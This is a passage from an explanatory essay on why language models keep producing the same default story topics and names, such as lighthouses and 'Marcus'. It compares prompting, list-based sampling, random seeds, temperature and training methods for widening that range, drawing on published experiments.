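The expected share of users who get the subject they want is an average of 40%, 35% and 25%, weighted by how often the model picks each subject. The highest possible share is 40%, which the model reaches by always choosing A. If it instead picks subjects in the same proportions as users want them, it satisfies only 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25², or 34.5%, of users.

| What the chatbot does | Satisfied by the first story | Satisfied within two stories |
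|---|---|---|
| Always writes about A | 40% | 40% |
| Picks at random in the same proportions as people's wishes | 34.5% | 56.8% |
| Writes about A, then about B if asked for another | 40% | 75% |
| Asks first, or offers all three | 100% | 100% |

Variety helps when people ask again. The approach in the third row does better than random choice at both stages, but it usually works only if the second request comes in the same conversation.

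Variety also helps on the first story if the default is a poor guess. A model that always wrote about C would satisfy only 25% of users, so choosing at random would do better. Nobody has measured what people who type "write a story" want, so it isn't known whether lighthouses are closer to A or to C.

Asking satisfies everyone in this example because everyone knows what they want and answering is free. In practice, some people don't mind what they get. Suppose that half don't, and the other half are divided as before. Always choosing A then satisfies 70%, and a question would annoy many people for no benefit. If getting the right subject is worth 1 to a user and answering a question costs them c, asking is worthwhile on average only when

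c < 1 − (share the default already satisfies)

The limit is 0.6 in the original example and 0.3 when half the people don't mind. Offering three one-line ideas has a similar drawback, since people have to read them.

The example also gives no value to any subject except a person's favourite. Suppose instead that subject D is nobody's favourite, but everyone enjoys it 70% as much as their favourite and enjoys other subjects 30% as much. Always writing about A then gives an average of 0.58, and always writing about D gives 0.70. Counting requests would not identify D, because nobody asks for it by name. A gentle story about a lighthouse keeper might be this kind of subject, and so a sensible default even if nobody has specifically wanted one. Researchers could test this by asking people who made a request without naming a subject to rate the results.

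### One reader or a million

One could argue that a default subject such as the lighthouse only has to please the person reading the story, who usually sees just one. A harmless subject is unlikely to upset anyone, and a user who wants a different one can ask for it in a few words. The improvement in Athena's ratings also suggests that a developer can gain more by handling a few subjects well than by adding new ones.

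Jiang and colleagues object that the harm appears only across many users. They worry that people who repeatedly read similar answers will come to think alike. They found that 15.2% of the open-ended WildChat requests they studied involved brainstorming, where people take ideas directly from the model. Both sides can be right, since Doshi and Hauser reported in 2024 that generative AI made individuals' work more creative but the work as a whole less diverse.

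The size of the collective loss is unclear. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the "hivemind" in Jiang and colleagues' title exists, because there are no human answers for comparison. Neither paper measured whether similar outputs make people think alike, and a million people who each read one lighthouse story in passing may be no more alike afterwards.

In some cases, though, sameness also harms the individual user. Suppose 100 people each submit a chatbot's default story to a magazine that will print at most one story with a lighthouse in it. At the rate in Hamilton and Mimno's experiment, about 51 of the stories will have one, and the magazine will reject at least 50 of those however good they are. The same problem affects job applications, which were among the most common work tasks in the four-country study. Unlike a parent putting a child to bed, an applicant has a personal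 reason to want a letter that opens differently from everyone else's.

A parent who keeps coming back for stories could notice the same topics recurring. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, the typical participant had 60 conversations in their history, and a quarter had more than 190, so many people use a chatbot often enough to notice this repetition. Someone who typed "write a story" in a new chat every night for a month would get about 15 stories with a lighthouse in them.

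## What widens the range of default topics, and at what cost?

The simplest way to avoid a default topic, such as a lighthouse, is to name a different subject. That doesn't help people who have no subject in mind, or developers who want varied answers to a prompt that names none. In those cases something else has to choose the subject, and language models are much better at listing possible subjects than at choosing evenly among them.

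### Asking the model to be random

Asking a model directly for randomness does little to vary its answers. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten requests such as "Roll a six-sided die", five times each, and then repeated them with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. Both models answered "heads" to all ten coin flips and "4" to all ten die rolls.

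The researchers also recorded the probabilities the models assigned to their answers. The added words made GPT-4.1's choice of date somewhat more random, raising the entropy from 2.85 to 3.8 bits, but a uniformly random choice would have 8.51. DeepSeek's choice of playing card became less random, with the average probability of the card it picked rising from 0.6 to 0.994.

Longer instructions can help more, though not for every model. For the early 2026 essay *Marcus, Marcus, Marcus!*, Smith asked five Claude models for a random male or female first name, 37,500 times in all. Half the requests used a short instruction, and the other half told the model to consider names from every culture and period of history and to imagine them as a uniform distribution. The longer instruction more than doubled the number of different names and added one bit of entropy, which doubles the effective number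 of names.

For Sonnet 4.5, however, the longer instruction reduced entropy from 3.9 to 3.1 bits, or from about 15 to 9 effective names. Its most common male name had been Marcus, at 26%. With the longer instruction, 48% of its female names were Amara and 20% of its male names were Hiroshi. Smith concludes that the models had switched to names that signal diversity rather than sampling more evenly.

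The two most recent models in the experiment, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, reached about 6.3 bits, or 79 effective names, compared with 22 for Sonnet 4.5. These figures overstate the variety one user would see, because they combine male and female names, both instructions, and several kinds of random text added to the request. The requested sex alone contributes about one bit, since requests were split evenly between male and female names and only 11 of the 1,680 names appeared for both. Removing that bit leaves the newer models with about 39 effective names, some of which come from the other changes to the prompt. A single fixed request can produce much less variety, as when Opus 4.5 answered the short request for a male name with "Marcus" all 100 times.

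Telling a model what to avoid can reduce one kind of repetition but increase another. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, an instruction to avoid clichéd names made repetition slightly worse in 13 of 20 models, a change small enough to be chance. Giving each model a list of its 20 most-used names and telling it not to use them worked better. The chance that two characters shared one of the usual names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but the chance that they shared some other name reached 1.4%, the highest of the eight methods tested. Gemma, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock. The ban also produced stranger names, and the share of names in English stories that appear in US records fell from 52% to 20%. Banning a default topic such as lighthouses might similarly lead a model to overuse another, such as railway stations.

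General encouragement to be original can also make a model's ideas less relevant. For *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models*, Luo, King and colleagues had GPT-3.5 brainstorm on 50 subjects and another model rate the diversity and relevance of its ideas. Adding "Think outside the box" raised diversity only from 0.64 to 0.67. Using a different phrase of this kind each time raised it to 0.81 but lowered the share of relevant ideas from 99.7% to 86.5%. Keeping the earlier ideas in the conversation and asking for five more worked better than either, with a diversity of 0.91 and 98.1% of ideas relevant.

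### Asking for several options at once

A model can avoid repeating ideas that are already in its context. Verbalized sampling uses this by having the model write several answers in one message, each with a probability, from which the user or the software picks one. *Verbalized Sampling* provides a ready-made prompt for five responses, sampled at random from the full range of possibilities. Another version limits the responses to those with a probability below 0.10, and lowering that limit makes the answers more varied.

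The method asks for a list of answers instead of one. A model asked for one joke about coffee gives the most typical joke, but even the most typical list of five contains five different jokes. The paper argues that asking for probabilities brings the list closer to the range the base model learned. When Claude 4 Sonnet named US states with probabilities, the average probabilities over ten trials were close to the states' frequencies in a large collection of training text. Direct requests kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas.

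Verbalized sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the embedding diversity of direct requests across poems, stories and jokes. People also rated pairs of answers from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling also recovers some of the variety that post-training removes. The base model for Tülu 3 70B had a diversity score of 45.4% on poems. After preference training, the score was 10.8% with direct requests and about 30% with verbalized sampling.

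These tests don't measure default topics, because their prompts supplied a subject or the beginning of a text. But the printed examples show changes in subject as well as wording. From the opening "Without a goodbye," the direct method produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes and leaves a cold bed behind. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

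The probabilities may not be necessary. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers to simple questions when asked for a plain list of up to 100, and 87.2% when asked for probabilities too. Llama 8B did slightly better with probabilities, at 93.8% against 92.4%. In *Gacha Decoding*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also found that plain lists often beat verbalized sampling. They suggest this is because they tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 answers per request, far more than earlier tests. For short answers, most of the gain in variety probably comes from asking for a list. For stories, the human ratings favour including the probabilities.

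The main drawback is that the model writes five stories for someone who wanted one. Quality can also fall, especially in smaller models. Listing only the part that needs to vary takes less text. In the study of characters' names, each model wrote a story with blanks for the names and then listed five sets of names with probabilities. This reduced the chance that two characters shared a name by 89% on average. Adding a running count of names already used, and rejecting overused ones, raised the reduction to 95% but used 3.3 times the usual number of tokens.

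The average chance of a shared name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, as if the number of equally common names had risen from 14 to 250. This result doesn't show that the plots became more varied. Three readers compared small samples of stories without knowing the method. A majority preferred the new names in six of the eight pairs that weren't ties, but found the ordinary stories more creative in seven of ten. Either result could be due to chance.

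### Letting something else choose

A varied list doesn't help much if the model then picks its usual option. Geng and colleagues avoid this by having the model list the options and software choose among them at random. For a story about a dog, the model first identifies what needs to be chosen, such as the setting and the dog's role. It lists several settings, and the software picks one. The model then lists roles that suit that setting, and so on. Finally, it proposes several complete plans, the software picks one, and the model writes the story.

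The researchers tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time. The table gives Vendi scores for Claude Opus 4.8 with 128 answers per request. The scores include only answers whose quality exceeded 95% of the average for direct requests.

| Method | Everyday chat | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Model lists options, software picks | 10.6 | 10.1 |
| Model lists options and picks one itself | 5.3 | 6.8 |
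| Model makes each choice without a list | 5.7 | 7.5 |
| Model lists complete plans at once | 7.6 | 8.2 |

Listing the options did not help when the model also chose from the list, because it tended to pick from the middle. When software chose at random instead, the score on chat nearly doubled. With 256 answers per request, the full method produced 7.1 times the diversity of direct requests.

The story scores are some of the best evidence about subjects, because they average over eight features, including premise, setting and tone. But the requests came from WildChat users and probably often named a subject, so the gain for a request that names none, such as "write a story", could be larger or smaller.

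This method adds work to every answer. With five choices to make, the model would have to produce eight pieces of text: the list of choices, five lists of options, a set of plans and the story. Random selection also gives a strange option the same chance as a popular one, so it can satisfy fewer people on the first try than a well-chosen default, as the example with subjects A, B and C showed.

Drawing a subject at random from a prepared list uses far fewer resources. If the list has 100 subjects and the model writes about the one it is given, the effective number of topics is 100, whatever the model would have chosen otherwise. A language model can write the list, since its default topics then affect which subjects are on it but not how often each is drawn.

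Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, used this method to produce sets of 30,000 short stories for training other models. Longer topic lists gave more varied word sequences, the only kind of diversity they measured. The stories also became less like a collection written by people. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures this difference, rose from 2.45 for the least varied set to 3.02 for the most varied. A random list can therefore widen the range of topics without matching the subjects people write about.

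When only the subject is randomized, the model's defaults still shape the rest of the story. Zhang and colleagues vary more of the request by giving each answer its own short outline, with a tone, a perspective and a focus. Across five kinds of task and four models, this produced more varied answers than direct requests or random strings, and their quality was similar.

Random text unrelated to the request can also widen the range of answers, but the effect depends heavily on the model. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, put a random word before requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors" and sent each request 100 times. The median number of different answers rose from 18 to 35 for Gemma 3 4B, but only from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report the same figures for Gemma with meaningless strings as with real words, which looks like a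 copying error.

Smith found that random words could add more variety than random characters. Claude models gave 288 different names with no added text, 593 with 64 random characters, 672 with 16 random characters, and nearly 800 with the best random words. Some defaults persisted, and Opus 4.5 picked Marcus 111 times in a row despite receiving a new 32-character string each time.

Luo and colleagues go further and insert random text into the answer itself. Each sentence begins with a three-letter fragment such as "Fla", which the model might complete as "flag", "flame" or "flamenco". A random phrase inserted before each sentence adds more variation. GPT-5.1's average diversity score across five sets of prompts rose from 0.27 to 0.70, but the share of relevant answers to history questions from Reddit fell from 99.9% to 94.8%. The method also needs a step to correct the grammar.

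A model can also produce the random text itself. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random string, then use a fixed rule to turn that string into a choice. The resulting choices came close to the requested probabilities, and the method worked best with highly capable models. It needs no outside software, but it requires extra reasoning before each answer.

### Why temperature mostly changes the wording

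Temperature affects every word, but only a few words determine the subject. With the 99-to-1 odds of the earlier example, about 21 of every 22 stories are still set in the lighthouse at a temperature of 1.5. Suppose each of the next 800 words also has a 0.1% chance of being nonsensical. If nonsense counts as a single option at each step, raising the temperature to 1.5 increases the average number of nonsensical words from about one per story to about eight. Otherwise, the added randomness mainly affects choices such as "lamp" or "lantern", because nearly all the likely words after "lighthouse" fit a lighthouse.

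Post-training may well act like a low temperature on whole answers, as the derivation for typical text suggested. Raising the temperature on single words doesn't reverse this, because the model still chooses each word separately, without accounting for which complete stories are rare.

In experiments, raising the temperature produced a small gain in variety and then a loss of quality. When Luo and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's temperature from 1.4 to 1.6, the average number of distinct groups of ideas rose from 201 to 236, while relevance fell from 99.2% to 92.0%. Above 1.6, the number of groups also fell as the text became garbled. When they inserted fragments and phrases, they got 333 groups at 98.7% relevance.

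Geng and colleagues tried more extreme temperatures on GPT-OSS-120B, while limiting each choice to the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 3 with ten tokens to choose from, the quality-controlled story score fell from 5.25 to 3.07. At 5 with twenty tokens, it was 0.03, because almost no story was good enough to count. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* similarly hypothesizes that methods working on single tokens are unlikely to make narratives much more varied. Temperature can still help when combined with another method, as it did on poems, where using it with verbalized sampling improved the balance between diversity and quality.

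### Changing the model

Better prompts widen the range of topics only for the people who use them. Training could change the default for all users, but there is less evidence about its effect on topics.

One approach is to show the model several good answers to each training request. Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, compare this with the usual practice of keeping only one answer, which can make a single possibility look like the only correct one. They separate the uncertainty in the average training loss into two parts:

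Var = V_requests / N + V_answers / (N · K)

N is the number of requests and K is the number of answers kept for each. V_requests measures how much the loss varies between requests, and V_answers how much it varies among answers to the same request. More answers reduce only the second part. On a fixed budget, the best number of answers is

K* = √((V_answers / V_requests) · (C_request / C_answer))

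where the C terms are the costs of a new request and a new answer. If the two variances are equal and a request costs 25 times as much as an answer, the best choice is five answers per request.

In experiments by Amin and colleagues, training on several answers consistently improved how well models matched the range of valid answers, though this measure does not count topics. The improvement was greatest when the range was wide and the requests had few near-duplicates. The theory also suggests a limit for "write a story". Amin and colleagues recommend choosing the answers at random, because always keeping the highest-scoring ones can eliminate valid alternatives. But random selection preserves any biases in the answers' source. If a teacher model sets half its stories in lighthouses, about half the training stories will be set there too, however many the developer keeps. Widening the range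 would require a more varied source or a selection rule that favours answers that differ from each other.

Training can also reward variety directly. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) compares three models, DIVLM, DQO and DDPO. For each of 30 prompts, people rated sets of five stories on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DIVLM | 4.0 | 3.9 |
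| DQO | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| DDPO | 1.8 | 3.0 |

DIVLM's result shows that varied stories don't have to be worse. DDPO did relatively better on the automatic, embedding-based measure of diversity than in human judgments, possibly because people give less credit for variety when the stories are bad. A set of stories could therefore get a high embedding score even if the stories are bad. A single score for a whole set also doesn't show how much the subjects varied.

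Training a model against specific favourites, like banning them in a prompt, can lead to new favourites. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* includes a version of Gemma that other researchers had trained to avoid overused names and phrases. That version used those names less but developed new favourites.

Variety is also unwelcome in some tasks, such as looking up a date, so some researchers train models to vary their output only when it is useful. *CreativeInstruct* (2026) teaches models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to insert special tokens that switch them towards the base model's more varied output. *PRISM* (2026) also aims to produce variety on demand. Its tests include mathematics and code, where varied attempts help a model find solutions during reinforcement learning.

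In *CreativityNeuro*, Schapiro, Park and colleagues (2026) edited models without retraining them. They ran each model on pairs of prompts such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and scored each weight (a number learned in training) by its size and the strength of the signal it receives. They then took the weights that scored highly for the creative prompts but not for the plain ones, and multiplied them by a constant slightly or substantially above one. They tested this on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

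A group of 720 people rated the edited models' suggested uses for everyday objects as more original, by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, and more surprising, by 0.43. They also rated them as less useful; one suggestion was to turn a book into a giant marimba. Schapiro and colleagues report less repetition on all three of their creativity tests, but the models didn't choose their subject freely in any of them. The researchers also couldn't cleanly separate creative thinking from factual reasoning in the weights, so an edit that makes stories more varied might affect accuracy elsewhere. Such edits also require access to the weights.

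### Asking, suggesting and remembering

A chatbot can also let the user choose the topic. In the earlier comparison of asking with guessing, a wrong first story was final. In practice, the chatbot can write a story first and ask for a topic only if the user is unhappy with it.

Suppose a share p of users like the default, an unwanted first answer costs the others w in time and annoyance, and answering a question costs c. Asking first costs everyone c. Guessing first costs an average of (1 − p)(w + c), because only the people who dislike the first answer have to explain what they want. Asking first is therefore better when

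c < w · (1 − p) / p

If the default topic pleases 40% of people, asking a question is worthwhile as long as it causes less than 1.5 times as much trouble as a wrong answer. If the default pleases 70%, the limit falls to 0.43 times. A short story on the wrong topic causes little trouble, since a reader can tell from the first paragraph that it isn't what they wanted. A long research report on the wrong topic causes much more, so the agents in Wen and colleagues' study, which seldom asked for missing information, were guessing in the kind of task where a question is most likely to be worthwhile.

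Suggested topics make the question easier to answer, especially for people who don't know what they want until they see it. But if the model writes three new suggestions for each user, it may offer almost everyone the same ones, such as a lighthouse, a library and a clockmaker's shop. Drawing the suggestions from a long list would avoid this. A provider could also count subjects across conversations, as the method for characters' names does within a collection of stories.

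A chatbot that remembers a user's interests could make a better guess at a default topic. Memory could also increase variety across users while reducing it for each of them. Suppose ten people each have a different favourite among ten subjects, and each asks for many stories. The table gives the effective number of subjects, calculated from entropy, under four policies.

| How the chatbot picks a subject | One person's stories | Everyone's stories |
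|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse half the time, the other nine equally often | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Always the person's favourite | 1.0 | 10 |
| At random from all ten | 10 | 10 |
| Favourite half the time, otherwise at random from all ten | 5.3 | 10 |

Always using each person's favourite subject would look like a complete success in data pooled across users, even though each person would get the same subject every time. The mixed policy avoids most of that narrowing and gives people their favourite in 55% of stories. Whether they would prefer this to a wider range depends on the person. A child who loves dinosaurs may want a story about them every night, but a parent who mentioned dinosaurs only once may not.

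A chatbot could instead remember the subjects it has already written about for that person and avoid them, without having to guess the person's interests. GPT-3.5 did this within a single conversation when it could see its earlier ideas, and memory would extend it to separate conversations. This would help the parent who asks for a story every night, but the first story each new user gets would still often include a lighthouse.
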